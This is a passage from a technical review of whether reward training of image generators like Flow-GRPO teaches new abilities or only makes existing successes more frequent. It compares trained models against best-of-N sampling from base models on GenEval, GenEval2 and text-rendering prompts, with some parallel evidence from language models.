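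For images, this suggests counting successes across all prompts of the same kind. On a single prompt with a 2% success rate, getting 35 successful groups would take about 91 groups of 24 pictures, far more than most training prompts get. Across all position prompts, Flow-GRPO's released settings would produce 35 successful groups within about three rounds of sampling, by a rough calculation.

The figure of 35 almost certainly doesn't carry over. Sanchez-Corcuera and colleagues found that a lower learning rate alone could double or triple it. In a small training run by Zhang and Liu, again by a rough calculation, at least 500 groups must have contained a correct layout before scores rose by more than a few points on prompts that the base model had never solved.

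### The same dispute over language models

The best-known evidence for the argument comes from text. *What Outcome RL Buys* (Yang, 2026) reports that Yue and colleagues (2025) found that language models trained with outcome rewards do better than their base models on a single attempt but worse when both get hundreds of attempts. The base models could solve nearly every problem that the trained models could. *ProRL* (2025) reported the opposite after longer training. *AuXSpec* (2026) adds that the reported expansion in the range of solvable problems was largest where the starting model was weak.

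Several later studies support Yue and colleagues. *What Does an LLM Learn from Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) examined 29 school mathematics problems that a small model got right only after a short period of training. The base model solved each of the 29 within 64 samples. A single sample was right 23.5% of the time, so the problems were not very hard for it.

Yang compared 20 published models with their base models on physics and mathematics problems. Much of the improvement came from finishing an answer before the length limit or from being right more often on problems the base model could already solve. Problems that the base model answered wrongly in all eight attempts contributed at most 2.1 percentage points, after subtracting the reverse cases. Yang also checked 144 physics problems that only the trained model had solved, and just 3.5% of these successes held up on closer inspection.

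Because these models write out their reasoning, Yang could also look for new steps in it. In a sample of seemingly new steps that a person had confirmed, nine out of ten also appeared somewhere in the base model's answers. This comparison isn't possible for an image, which has no written steps.

Other results clearly contradict this argument. *AuXSpec* trained a model to write formal descriptions of what a program should do. Within 256 samples, the trained model solved 33 problems that the starting model did not, and the starting model solved one that the trained model did not. *Ring-Zero* (2026) tracked a trillion-parameter model through training. The share of problems it solved at least once in 1,024 attempts rose at first and then levelled off, while its success rate on a single attempt kept climbing. A study that measured only the later part of such a run would find only that existing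 successes became more frequent.

The starting point seems to matter as much as the length of training. In *RL Excursions during Pre-Training* (2026), reinforcement learning applied directly to a partly trained model improved its results with both 1 and 32 attempts. When the same model learned from worked examples first, reinforcement learning only made existing successes more frequent. All 20 of Yang's models started from models that already wrote long reasoning, which may have left little for training to add. But the starting point can't be the whole explanation, because the *AuXSpec* model had also learned from examples first.

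When a problem has a short answer, a model given hundreds of attempts will sometimes guess it. Qu (2026), in *Primitives and Paths*, warns that these lucky guesses make the base model look more capable than it is, and recommends inspecting the reasoning behind a sample of its successes.

Qu argues that both camps are right, but about different starting points, and tested this with two simple operations on five-digit numbers: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Three small language models learned each operation almost perfectly but were not trained to combine them. On 150 problems that required a combination, with 64 attempts at each, none of the models succeeded once.

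Qu then trained all three with the same reinforcement learning, rewarding only fully correct solutions. Two learned nothing. The third, Gemma-3-1B, reached an average success rate of 48%. Before this training, it had solved 6 of the 2,000 training problems at least once in 64 attempts.

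## How many base-model samples one trained sample is worth

Given enough attempts, a base model will produce almost anything that its trained version can. Two studies from November 2026, one by Zhang and Liu and one by Bhatnagar, measured how many attempts this takes for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, compared with the version that Flow-GRPO's developers trained on the GenEval reward and released. On most kinds of prompt, the best of about ten or fewer base-model pictures matches one picture from the trained model, provided the best one is always picked. On prompts that ask for a position, neither study found a number of base-model pictures that was enough.

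### Putting a number on a gain

The exchange rate is the number of base-model samples it takes to match one sample of the trained model. If a perfect picker chooses among the samples, it is

k\* = the smallest k for which the base model's pass@k is at least the trained model's pass@1

Bhatnagar also measures the exchange rate with pickers that a user could run, replacing pass@k with the accuracy of best-of-k under each picker. A poor picker needs more base-model samples to match one sample from the trained model, and with some pickers best-of-k never reaches the trained model's accuracy.

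On GenEval's two-object prompts, the base model succeeds on 50% of seeds and the trained model on 95%, and one trained sample is worth 10 base-model samples. Five would be enough if every prompt had the same 50% success rate, but the harder prompts need many more.

Zhang and Liu also use the exchange rate to label gains. They drew 32 samples per prompt from each model. They call a skill sharpened if k\* is at most 32 and training raises pass@32 by no more than 0.02, unlocked if no k up to 32 is enough to match one trained sample, and mixed otherwise. The pass@32 condition catches gains that a low exchange rate would hide, as when a model becomes more reliable on prompts it could already solve and also begins to solve new ones. A single prompt counts as unlocked if the trained model succeeds where all 32 base-model samples failed.

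### Six skills in one benchmark

Zhang and Liu used the 553 official GenEval prompts, none of which is in the training set, and gave both models the same seeds. The results under their strict rule, which requires exactly the requested number of objects, were:

| Kind of prompt | Base model, one sample | Trained model, one sample | Base model, at least one success in 32 | Exchange rate | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
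| one object | 84% | 98% | 100% | 4 | sharpened |
| two objects | 50% | 95% | 99% | 10 | sharpened |
| counting | 55% | 94% | 99% | 8 | sharpened |
| colour | 71% | 89% | 96% | 5 | sharpened |
| position | 16% | 94% | 69% | more than 128 | unlocked |
| two coloured objects | 37% | 79% | 90% | 8 | mixed |
| all prompts | 51% | 91% | 92% | 31 | |

On the four sharpened skills, the base model had already solved 347 of the 353 prompts at least once, which left little room for training to do anything but sharpen. The exchange rate therefore measures how large the gain was but not whether training could have gone further. Of the six remaining prompts, the trained model solved three, including "a carrot and a couch", which went from 0 to 31 successes in 32. The other three, all about colour, stayed at zero.

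One trained sample is worth 31 base-model samples on the benchmark average, but between 4 and 10 on five of the skills and more than 128 on the sixth, position. The average falls in between because successes on one kind of prompt can make up for failures on another. By a rough calculation, 32 base-model samples solve about 25 fewer position prompts than one trained sample does and about 27 more of the other prompts, and the two differences cancel at around 31 samples. Without the position prompts, one trained sample would be worth at most 10 base-model samples on the benchmark, and with more of them it would soon be worth over 32.

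### Rare successes on position prompts

On position prompts, the base model's pass@k is 0.81 at 64 samples and 0.89 at 128, while the trained model scores 0.94 with one sample. The base model's score is still rising by about eight points with each doubling, so it would probably match the trained model, on average, with a few hundred samples.

This makes "unlocked" a matter of degree. Of the 31 position prompts that the base model failed on all of its first 32 seeds, 20 had between one and seven successes by the 128th seed. The other 11 had none, but Zhang and Liu calculate that no success in 128 samples still allows a true success rate of up to 2.3%, at 95% confidence. On most of these prompts, and possibly all of them, training made a rare success common. The trained model solves the 31 prompts on 93% of seeds, so the odds of success rose several hundredfold, far more than the typical sixfold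 rise in Bhatnagar's test of a uniform shift.

The final success rate on these prompts also has little to do with the starting point:

| Base-model successes in 32 samples | Position prompts after training | All other prompts after training |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93% | 31% |
| 1–2 | 91% | 44% |
| 3–8 | 97% | 82% |
| 9–16 | 95% | 93% |

Zhang and Liu give this comparison the most weight because it works even for skills on which the base model has little room to improve. If training had only reweighted each prompt's existing successes, prompts that started higher should have ended higher, as they did for the other skills. The results also don't fit a reweighting strong enough to bring every prompt close to 100% wherever it started. If the odds had risen several hundredfold on all position prompts, those with 9 to 16 successes would have ended well above 99%, but they ended at 95%.

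The comparison doesn't show why position prompts behaved differently. They shared a defect, made up much of the training data, and had the most room to improve. Zhang and Liu acknowledge that these explanations can't be separated using the released models.

### How much of the gain selection could replace

Training raised the overall success rate from 51% to 91%. Zhang and Liu estimated how much of this gain a user could have had by selecting among base-model samples instead. They credited each prompt with the base model's pass@k, the chance that at least one of k samples succeeds, and capped it at the trained model's success rate so that a surplus on one prompt couldn't hide a shortfall on another. Selecting from eight samples recovers only 41% of the gain on positions, compared with 90% on the other five skills. Selecting from 32 raises the figure for positions to only 63%.

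Only 15% of the total gain came from prompts that the base model had failed in all 32 samples, but this is a strict measure of unlocking. The other 85% includes the gain on every position prompt that the base model got right even once. A prompt that went from one success in 32 to 31 in 32 counts as already solved, although a user of the base model would hardly ever have seen a correct picture.

Scaling down the released model's adapter applies only part of the training. At half strength, the model drew position prompts correctly on 59% of seeds (pass@1), and at least one of 16 samples was correct for 96% of prompts (pass@16), up from 60% for the base model. On the four sharpened skills, pass@1 rose steadily with the adapter's strength, while pass@16 changed by at most 5 percentage points. Pass@16 rises ahead of pass@1 whenever a low success rate goes up, so this order alone is not evidence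 that the model first learns to reach a layout and later learns to do so reliably.

### Colours on the right objects, and writing

For a prompt with two coloured objects, such as "a purple suitcase and an orange pizza", the image must have each colour on the right object. This skill is labelled mixed. One trained sample was worth eight base-model samples, which suggests sharpening, but pass@32 also rose by 0.08, and nine of the ten prompts without a base-model success gained at least one. Most of the ten remained unreliable, with an average success rate of 24%. The mixed label depends partly on the scoring rule. Six of the ten prompts had failed only because the pictures contained an extra object, which GenEval's official rule allows, and under that rule the skill counts as sharpened. The labels for the other five skills are the same under both rules.

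Rendering text in pictures gave a similar result. Zhang and Liu tested a second Flow-GRPO model, trained with a text reader scoring its pictures, on 200 new prompts that each asked for a quoted string. They counted a picture as correct only if the reader returned the string exactly.

| Length of the string | Base model, one sample | Trained model, one sample | Exchange rate | Rise in pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
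| up to 13 characters | 28% | 73% | 10 | 0.11 |
| 14 to 16 | 16% | 65% | 14 | 0.21 |
| 17 or more | 10% | 51% | 11 | 0.26 |

The exchange rate hardly depends on string length, but pass@32 rises most for long strings, where the base model's pass@32 was lowest. The trained model correctly wrote 37 of the 42 strings that the base model got wrong in all 32 samples. "Unlock Secrets" went from 0 to 28 successes, while neither model ever wrote "Mitochondria Powerhouse". The final success rate depended strongly on the starting one, unlike for positions. It was 35% for strings that the base model never wrote correctly and 93% for those it wrote correctly more than half the time. This fits with the model having to learn the skill partly string by string.

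### A test fixed in advance

Zhang and Liu checked whether pictures were correct with the same detector that had supplied the training reward, and the exchange rates assumed a perfect picker. Bhatnagar changed both. He wrote 398 new prompts in GenEval's style, 79 of which specify a position. Of the 398, 258 contain harder combinations of objects that the reward's detector can recognize, such as "three books and four bottles", and 140 use everyday objects that it can't, such as a crown or a pretzel. A picture passed only if both a vision-language model and a different object detector accepted it.

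The main picker was another vision-language model, InternVL3.5-8B, which answered one yes-or-no question about whether each picture showed the prompt. Before generating any test pictures, Bhatnagar wrote a plan that fixed the picker, the budget of 16 pictures and a single main test. He also tuned the base model's guidance setting on separate prompts to maximize the model's best-of-16 performance.

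One picture from the trained model was correct for 68.0% of prompts, compared with 41.2% for one from the base model. With a perfect picker, it took 7.5 base-model pictures to match one from the trained model (95% interval 5.9 to 10.0). The figure on GenEval was 31, even though the trained model is the same and position prompts make up nearly the same share of both sets (20% and 18%). The difference is probably due to the trained model's higher score on GenEval, 91%. The base model's curve has almost flattened at that level, so each further point takes many samples. On the harder prompts, the base model's curve is still climbing when it passes the trained model's 68%.

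With the real picker, the base model didn't catch up. Best-of-16 was correct for 58.8% of prompts, 9.3 points behind a single picture from the trained model, and doubling the number of pictures to 32 added only 1.5 points. The picker was the main obstacle, because a correct picture was among the 16 for 75.6% of prompts but the picker often chose an incorrect one. The base model also fell short with other pickers, including the GenEval reward itself. Using the real picker on 16 pictures from the trained model raised that model's accuracy to 77.8%.

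### What people saw

The two automatic judges gave different estimates of the gap, so Bhatnagar had three people, none of them an author, label pictures without being told which model had generated them. In the first check, they found the best-of-16 picture correct for 70.4% of prompts and the trained model's picture correct for 75.9%. In a second check, planned in advance on a new random draw, the trained model was 6.5 points ahead.

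These averages combine two very different groups of prompts. The table shows how far the chosen base-model picture was ahead of one trained picture, in percentage points, according to people:

| Who chose the base-model picture | Pictures to choose from | 319 prompts without a position | 79 prompts with a position |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8B picker, first check | 16 | +2.2 | −36.7 |
| 8B picker, second check | 16 | +1.6 | −39.2 |
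| larger picker (38B) | 16 | +5.6 | −34.2 |
| the two automatic judges | 8 | +0.3 | −48.1 |
| the two automatic judges | 32 | +4.1 | −40.5 |
| a person | 8 | +10.0 | −40.5 |

The last row comes closest to what a patient user would experience. A labeller looked at base-model pictures one at a time until one was correct, up to a limit of eight. On prompts without a position, at least one of the first three pictures was correct 76.2% of the time, compared with 75.9% for a single picture from the trained model. On prompts with a position, at least one of eight base-model pictures was correct for 52% of prompts, compared with 92% for a single picture from the trained model.

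This last comparison may favour the base model, because a person who sees several pictures for the same prompt in a row may judge them differently from a single picture among others. The six rows also share prompts, stored pictures and mostly the same two labellers, so they aren't independent confirmations. But a difference of 34 to 48 points is too large for either problem to explain, and Bhatnagar had specified the split by position in advance for the second check and the judges' choices.

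When prompts asked for two kinds of object in given numbers, people found best-of-16 ahead of the trained model by 18 points, and a perfect picker needed only 1.7 base-model pictures to match the trained model. The trained model may have gained so little here because its training prompts gave a number for only one kind of object. A perfect picker needed 5.5 pictures for prompts with three coloured objects, and 3.9 on average across all prompts that didn't specify a position.

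### Prompts that only the trained model solved

The average number of base-model samples that one trained sample is worth can't show whether the base model fails some prompts every time. Bhatnagar therefore generated up to 128 pictures with each model for every prompt that was hard for either model, and a person checked every prompt that the automatic judges marked as solved by only one model. Both models solved 362 of the 398 prompts, only the trained model solved 20, only the base model solved 3, and neither solved 13. After the labellers agreed on written rules for disputed colours and counts, the number solved only by the trained model was still 20, and the number solved only by the base model was 5.

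He then gave the base model 1,024 tries at each of the 20 prompts, and it solved ten, including "a crown right of a sunflower" and "five teddy bears". Eight of the other ten combined a position with unusual colours, as in "a green laptop left of a pink pizza". If a prompt had no success in 1,024 tries, its success rate is below about 0.3%, at 95% confidence, provided the judges didn't miss a correct picture. They may have missed some, since the person looked only at pictures that the judges had passed.

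The training prompts asked for colours or positions, never both, so the trained model's successes on the combined prompts came from putting together two things that training had rewarded separately. The base model occasionally gets a coloured object into the right position too, so these successes aren't strictly new. But a picture that turns up once in a thousand attempts has little practical value for a user.

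### Other models and training methods

FLUX.1-dev, a different flow model, gave much the same result with an adapter that other researchers had trained by Flow-GRPO. A single picture was correct for 46.0% of Bhatnagar's prompts before training and 70.3% after. With a perfect picker, one trained picture was worth 6.4 base-model pictures. When the real picker chose from 16 base-model pictures, its choice was correct on 8.1 percentage points fewer prompts than one trained picture. The gap was 29 points on position prompts and 3 on the others. These figures come only from the automatic judges, since nobody has labelled the pictures.

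DiffusionNFT learns from noised versions of finished pictures instead of using the probabilities of individual denoising steps. Training Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium this way with five rewards, including GenEval, gave an exchange rate of 5.2. The trained model also works without guidance, which halves the time per picture, so the base model with guidance needs about ten times as much computing to match one of its pictures. When the base model also ran without guidance, using the same computing per picture, the best of 32 samples chosen by a perfect picker did not match one sample from the trained model.

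For writing, Bhatnagar found that one trained sample was worth 3.3 base-model samples with a perfect picker and 5.6 with the text reader as the picker. Zhang and Liu's figure was 12. Half of Bhatnagar's prompts asked for longer strings than any in training, and his gain was smaller, from 33% to 58%, so fewer samples could match it. Writing is the only task in his study for which a picker that users could run was good enough for the base model to match the trained one, because a program that knows the requested text can check whether it is there.

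Some evidence also comes from X-Omni, which generates images as tokens. Geng and colleagues report that during its reinforcement learning, the reward "quickly surpassed" what best-of-N achieved with the model before that stage. They also argue that reinforcement learning is more limited for diffusion models because their samples vary too little. Their comparison uses the training reward, which adds up scores for beauty, agreement with the prompt and legible text. Prettier pictures alone could raise the total, so the result can't show whether X-Omni gained any new ability.

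### When the base model overtakes

In the results so far, the trained model usually keeps some lead even if both models may draw many samples. By the automatic judges in Bhatnagar's study, its lead in pass@k shrank from 26.8 points with one sample to 11.8 with 32, but didn't disappear. Wang and Ying (2026), in *Do Visual RL Gains Scale at Test Time?*, found a reversal. They tested the released Flow-GRPO model on GenEval2, a harder benchmark with prompts such as "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". A vision-language model answered a question about each element of the prompt, and its confidence in the right answers gave every picture a score between 0 and 1. The table shows the average score of the best picture among N:

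| N | Base model | Flow-GRPO |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.180 | 0.235 |
| 16 | 0.498 | 0.507 |
| 32 | 0.568 | 0.566 |
| 128 | 0.685 | 0.666 |

By this measure, one trained picture is worth fewer than two base-model pictures, and from 32 samples on the base model is ahead.

Their explanation starts from a model's ranking of its own pictures for a prompt, from worst (0) to best (1). If D(u) is the trained model's advantage at rank u, averaged over prompts, then its lead at best-of-N is

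lead at N = ∫ D(u) · N · u^(N − 1) du

With N = 1, every rank counts equally. With N = 128, 72% of the weight is on the best 1% of pictures. Training that improves the typical picture but slightly worsens the best ones will therefore raise the score at N = 1 and lower it at N = 128. Wang and Ying measured this effect on GenEval2. On prompts with nine or ten elements, training hardly changed the score of a single picture, and at 128 samples the trained models scored below the base model.

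The reversal doesn't happen on every task. On writing, the trained models stayed ahead, but their lead shrank. On predicted human preference, they kept most of their lead. BAGEL, another model that handles both text and pictures, also showed the reversal after similar training. The reversal remained when one vision-language model chose the pictures and another scored them.

These scores aren't directly comparable with pass@k, because a small rise in the judge's confidence counts as an improvement even if the picture was already correct. Still, the result is consistent with Bhatnagar's results on prompts that ask for specific numbers of two kinds of object, where training also helped little and the base model caught up by its second picture. A benchmark's average can favor either the base model or the trained one, depending on how many such prompts it contains.

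Wang and Ying mostly prevented the reversal by changing what training rewards. Flow-GRPO rewards a picture for scoring above its group's average. Their method, QUPO, rewards a picture for how much it raises the expected best score among k pictures, combined over values of k up to 16. A rare excellent picture then counts for more than a slight improvement in ordinary ones. The QUPO model scored 0.229 with one sample and 0.700 with 128, beating the base model at both sample counts.

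### What selection and training cost

Training costs a lot once, whereas best-of-N costs extra for every prompt. If training takes H hours on one processor, it has paid for itself after

3600 · H / (seconds for best-of-N − seconds for one picture)

prompts. On an A100 graphics processor, Bhatnagar measured 1.75 seconds for one picture from either model and 28.7 seconds for best-of-16, nearly all of it spent on drawing the pictures. The owner of the Flow-GRPO code puts the training of the GenEval model at about 2,000 processor-hours. Training is then cheaper than best-of-16 after about 267,000 prompts. A newer method that reaches the same GenEval score in about 90 hours on faster processors would bring this down to about 36,000.

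The break-even point depends on how many base-model samples one trained sample is worth. If four base-model pictures and a good picker were enough, as they roughly are for prompts that don't specify a position, training would save only 5.4 seconds per prompt, and it would take about 1.3 million prompts to recover the 2,000 hours. For prompts that do specify a position, there is no break-even point because even 16 base-model pictures don't match the trained model's quality. Best-of-N also needs a picker that can tell right pictures from wrong ones, and such a picker could usually serve as a training reward too.

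### Why pass@k is not a measure of skill

The number of base-model samples needed to match one trained sample shows what selection could achieve with the base model's lucky successes, but not whether the base model had any skill. It can make the base model seem more or less skilled than it was.

The base model from the earlier example always draws a cup beside an umbrella but on a random side, so four samples include at least one correct picture 94% of the time. If training taught it to follow the word "left" and it then succeeded on 94% of seeds, its exchange rate would be 4 and it would be labeled "sharpened", even though it had learned almost the whole skill.

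The real base model does the opposite. For "a dog right of a tie" it usually draws a dog wearing the tie. Zhang and Liu found both objects in 30 of 32 pictures and the requested arrangement in none. New seeds don't help much when the model keeps drawing the same scene, so the exchange rate is enormous. The rate can therefore be high because the base model repeats the same mistake, or low because its mistakes vary, so it doesn't measure how much the model learned in training.

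The exchange rate also becomes unstable when success rates are close to 100%. Under GenEval's more lenient official rule, the rate for one object rises from 4 to 13, although the trained model's success rate only goes from 98% to almost 100%. Most of those extra samples are needed to match the last percentage point. In Bhatnagar's study, the exchange rate is 22 for prompts with unfamiliar objects and only 6 for harder combinations of familiar ones, mainly because both models already do well on the unfamiliar objects.

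Whether a prompt counts as "never solved" depends on the number of samples and how they were judged. "A purple bear" scored zero on all 128 base-model samples because the detector classified the toy bears as teddy bears.

The evidence is narrow. Most of it comes from Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium and a few released models trained from it, and Zhang and Liu had no human labels. The position prompts in both studies use the short, fixed phrasing of the training prompts, so an exchange rate above 128 for "a cup left of an umbrella" might be much lower if a user described the same scene in their own words.

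## Whether the gain reaches new prompts, and what is lost

None of GenEval's test prompts appears in Flow-GRPO's training set, so the gains on them show some transfer. But a test prompt such as "a cup left of an umbrella" differs from a training prompt only in its pair of objects. The model has trained on both objects and on the same sentence template, and the scene contains only two things. Less of the gain remains when researchers change the objects, the wording or the number of things in the scene.

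### Objects left out of training

Zhang and Liu trained their own adapters for Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium with the Flow-GRPO code, using one graphics processor and groups of 8 pictures instead of 24. Their training prompts mentioned only 60 of the 80 kinds of object that GenEval's detector recognises.

The first run used 14,000 pictures and covered all of GenEval's skills except single objects. On prompts with held-out objects, the success rate rose from 46% to 53%, so the gain carried over to unfamiliar objects. But on every skill, generating two pictures with the base model and always keeping the better one would have succeeded at least as often. On prompts where the base model had failed with all 32 seeds, the trained model still failed about 98% of the time.

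The second run practised only position prompts, for much longer. The table shows success rates on position prompts, with separate columns for those that the base model never solved in 32 samples:

| Training pictures | All prompts, both objects practised | All prompts, both held out | Unsolved prompts, both practised | Unsolved prompts, one held out | Unsolved prompts, both held out |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
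| 0 | 17% | 17% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 26,000 | 24% | 25% | 3% | 1% | 4% |
| 44,000 | 30% | 25% | 14% | 3% | 6% |
| 64,000 | 40% | 31% | 23% | 5% | 9% |
| 78,000 | 53% | 40% | 45% | 11% | 14% |
| 95,000 | 54% | 42% | 41% | 12% | 13% |

After 26,000 pictures, the success rate had risen equally for practised and held-out objects, but the unsolved prompts had barely improved. Those prompts began to improve later, mainly where the model had practised both objects, and a single unfamiliar object was enough to limit the improvement. The last 17,000 pictures made little difference to any group, and Zhang and Liu don't know why.

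The three groups of unsolved prompts contain only 13, 16 and 17 prompts, but the gap is too large to be explained by how the prompts happened to be divided. The difficulty of the held-out objects also explains little of it. The released Flow-GRPO model, which was trained on the 20 held-out kinds, succeeds on 84% of seeds for prompts that contain them and 94% for the others. But all these figures come from one training run, and a second run might give different results.

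Training on a particular prompt made no measurable difference to its success rate. Of the 59 position prompts with two practised objects, 50 were in the training set and 9 were not, and after 78,000 pictures the success rate was 53% for both groups. Each training prompt came up only about once in the run, so the model had little opportunity to memorise any of them.

The nine new prompts did not lag behind the practised ones, which suggests that the model learned more than individual prompts. But the held-out objects improved more slowly than the practised objects, so it probably did not learn the meaning of "left of" all at once. Zhang and Liu suggest that the general skill builds up from many corrections to particular objects, which would explain why unfamiliar objects improve late.

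### What an early rise in reward means

Zhang and Liu conclude that an early rise in reward is no evidence that a model is acquiring a skill. The first run supports this conclusion for layout. The success rate for position prompts with held-out objects stayed at 18% while the rates for counting, colours and pairs of objects rose, so the average improved steadily. Even on position prompts alone, the reward can rise without any progress on layout, because Flow-GRPO's graded reward gives 0.75 for drawing both objects in the wrong arrangement.

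But their conclusion is too strong for skill in general. A success rate that rises from 46% to 53% on unfamiliar objects is a small gain in skill by the definition used here, since it holds across seeds and new prompts. The exchange rate is low partly because any small gain is worth only a few samples, as they acknowledge. An early rise shows that the model produces more of the successes it already had. To find out whether it is learning to solve anything new, a trainer has to track a fixed set of prompts that the base model fails, including some with objects left out of training.

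Zhang and Liu leave open whether the held-out objects would catch up with more training. A result from Bhatnagar suggests they mostly would. He wrote 19 position prompts with everyday objects outside GenEval's 80 kinds, such as a pretzel and a crown. The base model was right on 22% of seeds and the released Flow-GRPO model on 92%. The detector behind the training reward has no label for these objects, so training can't have rewarded the model for drawing them. The released model had trained on more kinds of object and far more pictures than Zhang and Liu's, and either difference could explain why it generalised better.

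Other skills improved on new prompts in the released model too. Its training set contained no single-object prompts, yet success on them rose from 84% to 98%. It contained only 160 different counting prompts, and success on new ones rose from 55% to 94%. But training on counting one kind of object hardly helped when Bhatnagar asked for two kinds in given numbers.

### The same request in other words

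Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *PromptRL*, tested the wording. They had a vision-language model paraphrase the GenEval prompts and compared the scores:

| Model | Original prompts | Reworded prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 3, no reward training | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.92 | 0.81 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.88 | 0.77 |

The rewording helped the untrained model and hurt both trained ones. Wang and colleagues infer that the trained models memorised surface features of the prompts instead of understanding the visual concepts. The results support a milder conclusion, because Flow-GRPO kept about half of its lead over the untrained model, which fell from 0.34 to 0.18, and a model that responded only to the template could not have scored 0.81. On prompts for written text, where the reward came from a text reader, the two trained models lost only 0.03.

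These scores average over all six GenEval skills. A second experiment suggests that position depends most on the wording. Wang and colleagues trained the image model FLUX.1-dev together with a small language model that rewords the prompts. Each group had eight pictures, and they varied how many of the eight came from the original prompt. The table shows how well the image model then did on the original prompts, without any rewording:

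| Pictures per group from the original prompt | Position | Counting | Two coloured objects | All six skills |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.51 | 0.84 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| 1 | 0.37 | 0.83 | 0.64 | 0.77 |
| 2 | 0.93 | 0.95 | 0.85 | 0.94 |
| 4 | 0.93 | 0.94 | 0.81 | 0.92 |

FLUX.1-dev scored 0.22 on position before training. After training only on reworded prompts, it scored 0.51 on the original ones, and adding two original prompts to each group raised this to 0.93. The layout skill therefore carried over only partly from one style of sentence to another, while most other skills carried over well.

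Including one original prompt in each group gave worse results than including none. Wang and colleagues explain that the language model soon learned to write prompts that suited the image model better. The single picture from the original prompt then usually scored below the group's average, so training pushed the image model away from it. When a group included two or more original prompts, their pictures could also be compared with each other.

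With two originals per group, the finished system scores 0.94 on the original prompts and 0.97 when its own language model rewords them. Both sets of prompts use wording from the system's training. Testing whether the model understands "left of" would require sentences written by users, which would be harder.

### More things in one picture

GenEval2's prompts combine more requirements, as in "two flamingos and five pink rabbits". On these prompts, the released Flow-GRPO model scores higher than the base model when each makes one picture, but lower when each is judged by the best of 128. Wang and Ying explain this with a theorem that has a short proof.

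Take one prompt, and let Q(u) be the score at rank u, meaning that a share u of the model's pictures score no higher. Drawing a picture is then the same as drawing a number u evenly between 0 and 1 and looking up Q(u). A higher rank never has a lower score, so the best of N pictures is the one with the highest rank. The chance that all N ranks are at or below u is u^N. The derivative of this, N · u^(N − 1), is the probability density of the highest rank, so

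average best score among N = ∫ Q(u) · N · u^(N − 1) du

with u running from 0 to 1. Subtracting the base model's integral from the trained model's, and averaging over prompts, gives the trained model's lead at each N.

A made-up pattern shows how little has to go wrong. Suppose training raises the score by 0.06 at every rank except the top 4%, where it lowers the score by 0.02. The lead is then

0.06 · 0.96^N − 0.02 · (1 − 0.96^N)

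which is 0.057 for one picture, 0.002 for the best of 32 and −0.020 for the best of 128. The measured leads are 0.055, −0.002 and −0.019. A slight loss among the best pictures is enough to reverse the result, although 96% of the model's pictures have improved.

The theorem holds for any two models and any score, so it can't explain why the best pictures got worse. Wang and Ying did find the same reversal with four training methods. GRPO-Guard is a version of Flow-GRPO with a different clipping rule, and AWM (advantage weighted matching) uses a weighted form of the original training loss. Two of the four methods work without guidance, so the table gives the base model's scores both ways:

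| Model | One picture | Best of 128 |
|---|---|---|
| Base model with guidance | 0.180 | 0.685 |
| Flow-GRPO | 0.235 | 0.666 |
| GRPO-Guard | 0.240 | 0.644 |
| Base model without guidance | 0.100 | 0.606 |
| DiffusionNFT | 0.183 | 0.561 |
| AWM | 0.204 | 0.581 |

ConceptMix, another benchmark of prompts that combine several requirements, showed the same reversal with fewer pictures per prompt. Flow-GRPO led with one picture (0.455 against 0.411), but was slightly behind with the best of 8 and further behind with the best of 128 (0.823 against 0.854).

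Too much training doesn't seem to be the cause, because stopping earlier would have made the results worse. Wang and Ying also tested an earlier Flow-GRPO checkpoint, with a GenEval score of 0.88. It fell behind the base model at just four pictures and reached only 0.632 with 128. The released model, with a GenEval score of 0.95, did better at every number of pictures.

### Why writing and preference scores hold up better

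Wang and Ying tested written text on 800 prompts whose texts were about twice as long as those in training. The trained models' lead shrank but never disappeared. Some shrinking is unavoidable, because no picture can score higher than 1 and the best of many pictures from either model scores close to that.

For human preference, they trained with one preference predictor, PickScore, and tested with another, HPSv2, on new prompts. The trained models kept most of their lead here because their scores had risen at nearly every rank. This is likely because a model can raise its preference scores by changing the general style of all its pictures, which improves the best ones along with the rest, while a more attractive style doesn't help it draw exactly five rabbits.

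### Rewarding the best of several pictures

QUPO (quantile utility policy optimisation), the method with which Wang and Ying mostly prevented the reversal, maximises

q(1) · B(1) + q(2) · B(2) + … + q(T) · B(T)

where B(k) is the average best score among k pictures and q(k) is the weight on it. With T = 1 this is ordinary training for the average reward. Their preferred setting is T = 16 with q(k) = 1/√k.

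Each picture's credit depends on how much it adds to a selection of k pictures from its training group:

credit at k = average best score of the selections that include the picture − average best score of those that leave it out

The total credit is the sum over k of k · q(k) times the credit at k.

Suppose pictures are scored pass or fail, and only one in a group of 24 passes. Every selection that includes it scores 1 and every other selection scores 0, so its credit is 1 at every k. If 12 of the 24 pass, a correct picture's credit is 0.52 at k = 1, 0.06 at k = 4 and 0 at k = 16, since any 16 of the remaining pictures include another success. Training therefore pushes strongly to keep rare successes and only weakly to make common ones more common.

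This should help because, by the theorem, raising B(k) means raising the scores near the top of the ranking, which are also the scores that matter when a user generates many pictures.

On GenEval2, the QUPO model beats the base model whether each generates one picture or 128. Elsewhere it mainly preserves the base model's performance. On ConceptMix, the best of 128 scores 0.856 with QUPO and 0.854 with the base model. On BAGEL, the best of 64 scores 0.718 with QUPO, 0.717 with the base model and 0.689 after ordinary reward training. QUPO is also less accurate on the benchmark it trains on, scoring 0.88 on GenEval, compared with 0.95 for the released Flow-GRPO model.

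The reversal still occurred with T = 1, where the model scored 0.207 with one picture but fell behind the base model with the best of 128, at 0.673. Unlike Flow-GRPO, this version doesn't divide by the group's standard deviation, which rules out that division as the explanation. Rewarding only the best of 16 prevented the reversal, but a single picture then scored 0.191, barely above the base model. Wang and Ying also found that shifting weight towards larger k, with the total held fixed, raised the score for 128 pictures and lowered it for one. The best weights therefore depend on how many pictures users will generate.

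### Pictures that look alike

Reward training also makes the pictures for one prompt more alike. Zhang and Liu compared eight pictures per prompt using DINOv2, a network that turns a picture into a list of numbers so that similar pictures get similar lists. The average distance between pictures fell from 0.36 to 0.24.

Some loss of variety is harmless, because pictures can be wrong in many ways and removing the wrong ones reduces variety. Zhang and Liu therefore repeated the measurement on correct pictures alone, using the 127 prompts for which each model had at least three correct pictures. The distance still fell from 0.34 to 0.24, so most of the loss was among pictures that a user might have wanted.

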